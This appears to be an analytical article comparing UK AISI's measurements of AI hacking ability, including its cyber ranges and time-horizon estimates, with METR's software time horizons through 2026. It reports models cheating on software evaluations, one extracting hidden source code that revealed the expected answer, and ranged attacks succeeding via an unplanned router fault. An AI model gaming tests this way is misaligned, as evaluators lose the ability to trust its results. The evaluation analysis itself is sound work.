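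Release dates offer only a rough clue to which model is behind a rise. If both lines step up at the same date, the same model may be responsible, but leading models often come out close together. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, for example, were released about six weeks apart, which is little more than a tenth of the distance between consecutive year marks on AISI's charts. The marks for reasoning models identify only the type of model, and several companies were selling that type by 2025.

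AISI's April 2026 post partly fills this gap for cyber by plotting individual models by name. It has no matching list for the software tasks, so it doesn't help much in comparing the same models' hacking and programming results.

Lines that track the best score so far can never fall, so any two of them will look related if both cover a period of progress. They also hide the clearest evidence that cyber and software engineering skills don't always improve together, which would be a new model that is better than its predecessor in one domain and worse in the other. o1 beat the upgraded Sonnet on Cybench but scored lower on AISI's software tasks, and a chart of best scores would show only its lead in hacking.

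The best score also tends to benefit from luck. If ten models all had a true success rate of 40%, and luck in individual attempts typically moved each model's score by 3 points, the highest score would average about 45%. This effect raises both lines a little, but it matters for the comparison only if AISI tested many more models in one domain than in the other, or if one set of tasks was much smaller.

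### What AISI says about the likeness

AISI cautiously links its software and cyber results. It writes that the rise in software success "is reflected in other domains we test as well", then discusses the length of its hacking tasks. It adds that doubling times are similar across domains, though they may not carry over exactly. AISI cites Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that measures the length of task AI models can complete. METR found the same broad growth in mathematics, visual computer use and competitive programming.

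AISI's claim is about the pace of progress. AISI does not say that hacking and programming scores jump with the same models, or that they rank models in the same order. It also does not calculate a doubling time from its own software tasks, so it compares its own hacking results with another organisation's results for other skills.

The report also suggests why results in several domains might improve together. AISI describes models that plan, use tools and pursue subgoals, and it attributes recent progress to better reasoning combined with better scaffolds. All of these help with hacking as much as with programming. They are also general enough to help with RepliBench, which is consistent with the third series improving at a similar pace.

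In May 2026, UK AISI described software engineering as "a skillset related to cyber, but broader". If that is right, improvements in the skills the two fields share would raise both sets of scores, but a gap could open whenever AI developers concentrated on skills that matter mainly to one field. These could be programming skills that hackers hardly need, such as designing a user interface or keeping a large project tidy, or specialist hacking knowledge that most programmers never use.

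## AISI's cyber time horizon beside METR's software time horizon

A time horizon measures both hacking and programming tasks by how long they take a person, so the two can be compared on one scale. AISI's experience levels and length bands did not allow this. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using results from METR, which developed the time horizon method.

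### How to calculate a time horizon

The method starts with timing people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks for the original software series. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the length of each task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For two times, that is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

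Models then attempt each task several times, about eight in the original study, and the researchers fit a logistic curve that relates success to task length. If t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the chance of success p is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The equation is simpler in log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task of length h, so its log-odds of success are zero. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by β, which varies by model. An 80% chance has log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

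For example, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The first is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings. The log-odds of 80% success are 1.39, so β is 1.39/2.45 ≈ 0.57. A one-hour task is 1.19 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so its log-odds of success are 0.57 × 1.19 ≈ 0.68, or a 66% chance. The same calculation for an eight-hour task gives 26%.

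Finally, the researchers plot the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates and fit a straight line. If the line rises by b doublings a month, the doubling time is 1/b months. With only two models, the line passes through both points. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. GPT-5 came out 29 months later with a horizon of 137 minutes, about 34 times as long. That is 5.1 doublings, or one every 5.7 months.

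A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

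Tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty, and a suite containing tasks that are easy for their length will raise the horizon of every model tested on it. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon.

### AISI's estimates for hacking

In November 2025, AISI first estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. This matches the chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, where AISI calls the figure an upper bound, so progress may have been faster. The chart starts in early 2023 with a 50% horizon of less than ten minutes. Over the roughly 28 months to mid-2025, doubling every eight months would multiply the horizon by 2^(28/8), or about 11, so a 6-minute horizon would grow to 68 minutes.

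The February 2026 estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, using the 80% horizon and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. It starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the chart in the *Trends Report* goes back to early 2023. Leaving out the slower early period shortens the doubling time by itself, so progress did not necessarily speed up over that winter.

METR's software doubling time is also shorter for recent models alone. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 6.8 months (207 days) for models released from 2019 to early 2025, but 4.7 months (143 days) when they used only models from 2024. The eight-month cyber figure should therefore be compared with METR's longer-run figure, and the 4.7-month cyber figure with a software figure that also starts in late 2024.

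Few models set a new record in a period this short, so AISI checked how much its estimate depended on any one of them. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check doesn't account for the choice of tasks or errors in their lengths.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. When UK AISI published the results in May 2026, it could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

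### What 4.7 months against 4.2 amounts to

AISI did its own calculation of the software doubling time from METR's 80% horizons, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview. The result was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. The 4.2-month figure is the better comparison for AISI's cyber doubling time of 4.7 months, which also predates Mythos Preview.

A time horizon that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(18/D) over 18 months, which is about 14 for hacking and 19 for software. A model series that started at 16 minutes in both fields would reach 3.8 hours in hacking and 5.2 hours in software. The hacking horizon would take about 20 months to grow as much as the software horizon grew in 18.

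This gap is within the uncertainty of the cyber estimate alone. The cyber time horizon would grow 12-fold in 18 months with a doubling time of 5.0 months, and 21-fold with one of 4.1 months. The software estimate is uncertain too, although AISI gives no range for it. METR's original estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, roughly 19% either side. If the 4.2-month doubling time for software were equally uncertain, its range would be 3.4 to 5.0 months. It is probably less certain than that, because it comes from a shorter period. The data are therefore consistent with AI improving at hacking a little more slowly than at software, at the same pace, or slightly faster.

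### Other estimates for hacking

Two studies from outside government applied METR's method to hacking. The first, by Peters (2025), tested models from the previous five years on five cyber benchmarks, whose tasks would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The horizon doubled about every five months, and the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes. In a follow-up note, Peters (2025) listed the study's limits, including that the models had only one attempt at each task.

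Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, conducted the second study with ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, AISI's November 2025 estimate | early 2023 to 2025 | 8 months |
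| Cyber, five benchmarks | mid-2020 to mid-2025 | about 5 months |
| Cyber, Lyptus Research | 2019 to early 2026 | 9.8 months |
| Software, METR | 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Cyber, AISI's February 2026 estimate | late 2024 to early 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Cyber, Lyptus Research | 2024 to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Software, AISI's calculation from METR's data | late 2024 to early 2026 | 4.2 months |

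Both cyber estimates show slower growth than the software estimate for the recent period. Over 18 months, the Lyptus figure implies about ninefold growth, less than half the growth in software. But the Lyptus doubling time is probably longer because the estimate includes models from early 2024, before reasoning models appeared.

Longer-run estimates of the doubling time for hacking range from about five to 9.8 months, with METR's 6.8 months for software in between. Two teams measuring the same skill over similar periods thus differed by a factor of almost two. AISI's recent cyber and software figures, 4.7 and 4.2 months, differ by only about an eighth, and a difference that small could easily come from the choice of tasks.

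### Levels as well as slopes

The best models of autumn 2025 were at about the same level in hacking and software engineering, with hacking perhaps slightly behind. UK AISI gives one cyber horizon in full: with 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. According to tdo, METR's 80% software horizons for leading models released a few months earlier were slightly longer, at 20 minutes for o3 and Claude Opus 4 and 25 minutes for GPT-5. At 4.2 months per doubling, a horizon would grow from 16 minutes to 20 in a little over a month, and to 25 in less than three.

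The gap looks wider for Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model. Lyptus estimated its 50% time horizon on hacking tasks at roughly three hours, with a budget of two million tokens. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives its software horizon as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A fourfold gap is two doublings, or more than eight months of progress at METR's recent rate. But the 95% confidence interval for the software figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gap could be less than twofold or more than twentyfold.

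The hours also depend on whom the researchers timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code, because the contractors didn't know the code. METR's horizons refer to people with little background knowledge of the task, such as a new hire, while AISI's refer to a "cyber expert". If AISI's experts were twice as fast as METR's professionals on tasks of equal difficulty, the cyber horizons would be half as long for models of equal ability. That alone could explain the gap between 16 minutes in cyber and 20 to 25 minutes in software.

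Time horizons differ far more in length between AISI's and Peters's cyber suites than between AISI's cyber suite and METR's software suite. In mid-2025, the best models' 50% horizon was over an hour on AISI's suite and six minutes on Peters's, at least a tenfold difference.

### When the task lengths are guesses

AISI timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest. METR relies less on estimates. Nguyen and Fithian found that it used an expert's estimate for 29% of its 228 tasks, which lacked usable times from human attempts.

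The effect on the doubling time depends on the kind of error. If experts guess twice the true time for every task, all the horizons double and the slope stays the same. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. Suppose each true doubling of length shows up as γ doublings in the estimates. Measured horizons then grow γ times as fast, so

measured doubling time = true doubling time / γ

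For example, experts might judge a task to be 16 times as long as another when it is actually eight times as long. Three doublings would then be measured as four, so γ would be 4/3, and a true doubling time of 6.3 months would be measured as 4.7 months. If experts instead underestimate the differences in length, γ is below one and the measured doubling time is too long. AISI says its estimates could be too high or too low, but doesn't indicate whether the error varies with task length.

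Something like this may have happened on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Its task lengths are people's estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer who knows the code. When Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from it, the doubling time was around 70 days, half the 143 days from METR's own tasks. They suggest that the estimates may be too low for the easier bugs in particular, which would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster. Changing the tasks and estimates therefore halved the doubling time within software engineering, a far larger change than the difference between AISI's cyber and software figures.

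Even accurate task times don't guarantee that equal proportional increases in length bring equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve in place of the straight line that normally links difficulty to the logarithm of length. In their fit, difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 fall within this flat stretch, so part of the growth in the software horizon since late 2024 may reflect fairly small gains in ability.

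That doesn't undermine METR's overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated ability instead of their time horizons, rescaled to match, the chart looked almost identical to METR's original. The flat stretch matters more for the comparison with hacking. If AISI's tasks become steadily harder between 2 and 30 minutes, a doubling in that range reflects a larger gain in ability in hacking than in software, and the two slopes would not measure the same amount of progress.

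One result suggests that human completion time means something similar in both suites. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared how long each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. The token counts rose roughly in step with human time for both METR's software tasks and AISI's hacking tasks, although individual tasks varied widely.

### Cyber tasks in the software suite

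METR describes the tasks in its suite as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Because the suite includes cybersecurity, a model that improves at hacking will also score better on METR's tasks, which explains some of the agreement between AISI's cyber figure and METR's software figure.

Removing the cyber tasks from METR's suite would probably have little effect on its slope or on the comparison with AISI's. Suppose that a fifth of METR's tasks were cyber tasks, that progress on them matched AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, and that each group contributed to the overall growth in proportion to its size. METR's doubling time of 4.2 months is 0.238 doublings a month, and AISI's 4.7 months is 0.213. Progress on the remaining tasks would then need to average (0.238 − 0.2 × 0.213) / 0.8, or about 0.244 doublings a month, which is a doubling time of 4.1 months.

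The level of a single model could shift more, because METR has relatively few long tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* notes that accuracy was still low on tasks of two to four hours, and guesses that this may be because Anthropic avoided training its models on cybersecurity. If so, weak hacking skills would have lowered a time horizon that readers take as a measure of programming ability. The post also argues that solving one extra task can be enough to keep a new model on METR's trend, which would make the mix of subjects among the long tasks matter even more.

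### Similar growth in other fields

Time horizons in different fields can grow at similar rates and still differ greatly in length. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use, where a model works from what is on the screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter.

Similar growth rates for hacking and programming could therefore reflect a general improvement in AI models, as AISI's self-replication results also suggested. The lengths of the time horizons are more informative than their growth rates here. AISI's 16-minute cyber horizon is much closer to METR's software horizon of 20 to 25 minutes than the software horizon is to the one for visual computer use. This suggests that programming shares more skills with hacking than with visual computer use.

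The method also works only if longer tasks are usually harder for models, and that isn't true of every kind of task. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. METR has no explanation for this. AISI accepts that its horizons are inexact, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but have no trouble with others that people find hard.

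### Both suites reach their limits in 2026

AISI's longest narrow hacking task takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. AISI had timed few people on these six tasks, so its time estimates for the longest tasks are the least certain.

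The logistic curve gives unreliable estimates for models this good. With GPT-5's β of 0.57, a model that succeeds 95% of the time on ten-hour tasks would have an 80% horizon of about 66 hours. Its log-odds of success are 2.94, which is 1.56 above the 1.39 needed for 80%, and dividing 1.56 by 0.57 gives 2.7 doublings. At 99% success, the horizon would be about 500 hours. In sixty attempts spread over six tasks, a model would fail three times on average at 95% success and less than once at 99%, so a couple of failures could change the estimate by a large factor. If a model never fails at any length, the formula gives no finite horizon.

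AISI's published horizons for the two models therefore have very wide error bars at the upper end. The token cap and simple scaffold keep success rates low enough for a horizon to be estimated. AISI says time horizons become impossible to calculate without the cap.

METR's suite reached a similar limit at about the same time. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In March, Cotra had already described the suite as nearly saturated and noted that METR more often had to guess the lengths of its long tasks. Statistical modelling choices also affect the results. METR (2026) found that capping task lengths at eight hours lowers 50% horizons by 10–15%.

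These limits make it hard to tell whether the two series jump at the same time. Adding Mythos Preview shortened METR's doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0, but the model far exceeded AISI's cyber trend. It may have improved more in hacking than in software, or METR's tasks may have been too easy to show the full gain in software. The two organisations also tested different versions of the model. AISI's May results come from a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in training), which did better on cyber tasks than the one AISI tested first. METR had not published a software time horizon for GPT-5.5, the other model that beat the cyber trend.

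The software time horizon may also have jumped, shortly before the cyber one did. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated 50% horizon was about 12 hours, up from about five. At that rate the horizon would double every two months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 begins at 5.3 hours, barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the jump might be mostly noise.

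### Newer estimates

In a July 2026 update, AISI found that the trend in its cyber results for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A 60% steeper trend divides the doubling time by 1.6. If the doubling time with 2.5 million tokens was still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months with 50 million.

On that estimate, models' hacking ability would be improving faster than their software ability, not slightly more slowly. The comparison would still be uneven, because METR sets its own token and time limits instead of using AISI's cap, and checks whether each model had a sufficient budget. Which ability appears to improve faster therefore depends partly on how many tokens the testers allow. AISI announced no newer cyber doubling time on its blog between July and late October 2026.

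In its July post, AISI also estimates the horizon of the best models at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Two hours is 7.5 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that growth would take almost 14 months, but Sonnet 4.5 was only about nine months old when AISI published the figure. This supports the view that hacking ability had moved ahead of its earlier trend by mid-2026. However, the two numbers come from different fitting methods, and two hours seems low for a suite on which Mythos Preview had completed every task of eight hours or more. The July fit penalises extreme values, which may pull down the horizons of models that almost never fail.

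METR dealt with the ceiling in its own suite by adding harder tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

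This difference helps explain why the earlier cyber and software horizons grew at similar rates. A script can mark both AISI's narrow hacking tasks, by checking the captured flag, and METR's original software tasks, by checking whether the program passes its tests. Developers have made rapid progress on tasks that can be marked this way by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. As METR adds work that no script can mark, its series will become less directly comparable with AISI's narrow suite but more representative of what software engineers and researchers do every day.

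## Attacks on simulated networks in 2026

In 2026, AISI's cyber ranges could still separate the best models, but its longest narrow hacking tasks no longer could. The range results changed abruptly twice. In April, AISI reported that a model had completed a range for the first time, and in December it reported that two models had solved a much harder one in every finished run. Software engineering scores for the same models show no equally clear jumps, partly because the two kinds of test work differently.

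### The three ranges

In a range, each step of the attack depends on earlier ones, so a model that gets stuck halfway never attempts the rest. On its two older ranges, AISI records how many steps a model completes as well as whether it reaches the end.

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company's network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Neither network has defenders, and AISI built a weak path into each for the model to find.

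Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. The network has no planted attack path. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim is to test whether models can discover and exploit an attack path on their own in such a network.

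The network has separate corporate, management and research parts. Its protections include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for attacks. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the model starts with a computer on the network but no login. AISI tells it only its objective, which is to gain administrator control of the research part.

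### The first completions

None of the 2025 models that AISI tested finished The Last Ones. In AISI's chart of average steps, the curve for GPT-4o, the earliest model shown, flattens early, while the newest models' curves climb steeply beyond a million tokens, as The Decoder notes. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, got halfway on average. The table shows later results, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

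| Model | The Last Ones, runs completed | The Last Ones, average steps | Cooling Tower, runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early checkpoint (April) | 3 of 10 | 22 | none |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | not given | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | 6 of 10 | not given | 3 of 10 |

AISI's first result for GPT-5.5 was 2 of 10, according to gentic.news, before UK AISI gave 3 of 10 in May.

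With only ten runs per model, luck could affect the results considerably. If Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos Preview were equally good and completed three of their 20 runs between them, Mythos Preview would account for all three about 10% of the time. Its average of six more steps is better evidence that it had improved. The gap between the two Mythos checkpoints is also uncertain, because if they were equally good, the newer one would still lead by 6 to 3 or more about 18% of the time. But luck is a less likely explanation given that the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower three times, which no other model had finished.

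The early checkpoint had stalled in the ordinary IT parts of Cooling Tower, so UK AISI did not take its failure as a sign that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A model can stall because it lacks hacking knowledge or because it plans poorly over a long run, for example by forgetting a password it found hours earlier. Only poor planning would also hold it back on a long software project, and completion counts alone can't separate the two causes.

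### How a smooth gain becomes a sudden one

Suppose a model completes each step of an attack with the same probability p, regardless of how the other steps went. Its chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. If the attack has 32 steps and p is 95%, the model completes 0.95³² ≈ 19% of its runs. If p is 99%, it completes 72%, nearly four times as many.

If a model has probability p of completing each step of an n-step attack, its chance of completing the whole attack is pⁿ. The average number of steps it completes before getting stuck is p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p), which changes much more evenly as p rises. The table shows a model whose failure rate per step keeps halving.

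| Failure rate per step | Average steps completed, of 32 | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 1.25% | 26.2 | 67% |

Each halving of the failure rate adds four to seven steps, but completions stay near zero until the failure rate falls below 10%, then rise sharply. A model with a 10% failure rate would complete none of its ten runs about 70% of the time, and would then look no better than a model with a 20% failure rate.

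The results for The Last Ones fit this pattern fairly well. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a failure rate of about 4.7% per step, and the early Mythos Preview averaged 22, which implies about 2.4%. At those rates, Opus 4.6 should have completed about 22% of its runs and Mythos Preview about 46%. They completed none and 30%, which is lower than predicted but within the range of chance for ten runs. The first completion of a range may therefore have required no more than halving the failure rate per step, or doubling the odds of success at each step.

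Results on AISI's expert-level narrow tasks suggest an improvement of about the same size. GPT-5.4, which never completed The Last Ones, succeeded in 52.4% of its attempts at these tasks, according to gentic.news. Mythos Preview scored 68.6% (73% in AISI's own April post) and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. The odds of success roughly doubled, from 1.1 to between 2.2 and 2.5.

The formula simplifies a real attack, because steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry a step until its tokens run out. If a range has one very hard step and 31 easy ones, its completion rate mostly measures whether a model can do the hard step. The rate can jump when a new model has that skill, even if the model is no more reliable at anything else.

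Mythos Preview's cyber gain also appears unusually large on graded tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the newer version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

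The index includes AISI's narrow tasks and The Last Ones, so it isn't fully independent evidence. But it scores The Last Ones by the average share of steps completed instead of the share of runs completed, and much of Mythos Preview's lead came from other tests, including ExploitBench. All-or-nothing scoring made the April jump look sharper, but it doesn't account for all of it.

### Zero Energy in December

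OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that such progress changes the risk for all organisations.

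Luck can't explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A model that solved the range three times in four would succeed 11 times in a row only about 4% of the time. If Sol had ten attempts and a one-in-four chance on each, it would fail them all about 6% of the time. Even on a cautious reading, the success rate rose from at most a quarter to at least three quarters. For a 32-step attack, the failure rate per step would have to fall from about 4.2% to 0.9% to produce that rise. This is nearly a fivefold improvement, whereas a twofold one would account for April's result.

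Zero Energy has no planted route, and therefore no fixed number of steps, so that figure is only an illustration. A single hard obstacle may be a better explanation. AISI saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. If solving the range requires some original research, a model that can't do it will fail every run, however reliable it is at routine steps.

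The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy and on simpler hacking tests. OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym, a set of 898 vulnerabilities that models must turn into working exploits. The last three rows come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which the security company Irregular used self-contained challenges that each test one kind of skill.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
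|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, finished runs solved | none | 11 of 11 |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Irregular, network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular, evasion | 51% | 52% |

On ExploitGym, where scores were well below the maximum, the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.7. Performance on evasion hardly changed. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on three of the other tests, so they can't measure how far its ability exceeds their difficulty. A small gain near the top of such a test can still matter a great deal in a long attack, because a model that succeeds at 94% of individual tasks would complete ten similar ones in a row only 54% of the time.

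When two models solve every run, they can be compared only on speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. These times are the hours the model spent working, so they can't be compared with the 20 hours a person would need for The Last Ones.

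### The conditions behind the December result

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network's security software responded automatically, but no team of people or AI agents investigated alerts or tried to remove the attacker. AISI also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

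The models also started closer to their goal than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The success rate might have been lower if they had needed to complete that stage. If GPT-6 Astra had a 95% chance of getting through it, its completion rate would fall by only a twentieth, but if the stage contained an obstacle the model couldn't get past, the rate would fall to zero.

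These conditions make it risky to generalise from Zero Energy to real companies, many of which rely on cloud services that the range doesn't include. In Irregular's own tests, GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The conditions matter less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the range that both Astra models solved.

### Did software scores jump in April?

METR's tasks could show only a small jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, however large the true gain was, because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours and measurements are reliable only up to 16 hours. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to Aigazine.

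METR also tested only an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI found a gap in hacking ability between the early and launch versions, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* argues that a similar gap may exist in software. Its author had used a broader index of the model's capabilities to predict that the launch version would have a time horizon of 40.3 hours on software tasks.

That forecast would put the software gain close to the cyber gain. An increase from 12 to 40.3 hours is about 1.75 doublings, or a little over seven months of progress at METR's recent rate of 4.2 months per doubling. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out about two months apart, so the newer model would be about five months ahead of that trend in software. Epoch AI estimates seven months for cyber, with an interval that easily includes five. But the software number is a prediction that METR could not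 have confirmed with its tasks, so it shows only that a software jump of similar size is plausible.

METR's software estimates may have jumped earlier, with Opus 4.6, but that model never finished the cyber range The Last Ones. Finishing requires every step in the chain to succeed, so a large gain in reliability could have raised Opus 4.6's average to 16 steps without producing a completion in ten runs.

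### Did software scores jump with GPT-6 Astra?

The starting point for this comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, is very uncertain because it depends almost entirely on how METR treats the model's attempts to cheat. METR (2026) tested Sol on its software tasks in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

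| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of existing models in software and research tasks.

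*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found a horizon of about one human work week for GPT-6 Astra. If that means 40 hours and Sol's true horizon was 11.3 hours, the horizon would have doubled every 2.7 months in the five months between the two publications, faster than the 3.6 months Faisal gives for the best models. But 40 hours is also the upper end of Sol's confidence interval, so there may have been no gain. METR had also added harder tasks in the meantime, which makes the two figures even less comparable.

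Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general capability index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Astra's overall score was the highest of any model, but its software engineering score of 164 was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did, however, solve a cyber range that AISI had expected to remain unsolved for much longer.

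This is the clearest sign in 2026 that hacking ability can improve sharply without a similar improvement in software engineering. The evidence is incomplete because the December results cover only OpenAI's models. UK AISI expects to test other developers' models later. If Fable 5.1, the leader in software engineering, also solved Zero Energy, it would be at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra on that hacking test, and high software scores might have given some warning of the improvement in hacking. If it failed, the two fields would rank the models differently.

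Cyber ranges can reward behavior that METR counts as cheating in software tests. Under METR's standard method, a model that breaks into the test environment to find the answer fails the software test. In Zero Energy, the models used a router fault that AISI didn't know about, and AISI still counted the runs as successes. Finding an unplanned way in is a large part of hacking, so a model that becomes better at it and more inclined to try it could score higher on cyber ranges while its software score falls.

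### One attack repeated, or many tasks

A software time horizon also comes from tasks that a model passes or fails, and long programming tasks are chains of steps too, so a wrong design decision early on may mean the program never works. But METR combines many tasks of different lengths, so the overall result rises smoothly as models become reliable at one task after another. AISI repeats a single attack, so a modest improvement can turn most of the model's runs from failures into successes at once.

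Cyber scores can also rise gradually when a test contains several different attacks. CyScenarioBench, another test from Irregular, uses a set of attack scenarios and counts only the runs that a model completes from start to finish. Epoch AI lists scores of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview is from the same model family that raised completions of The Last Ones from none to six in ten, but the CyScenarioBench scores show no such sharp jump.

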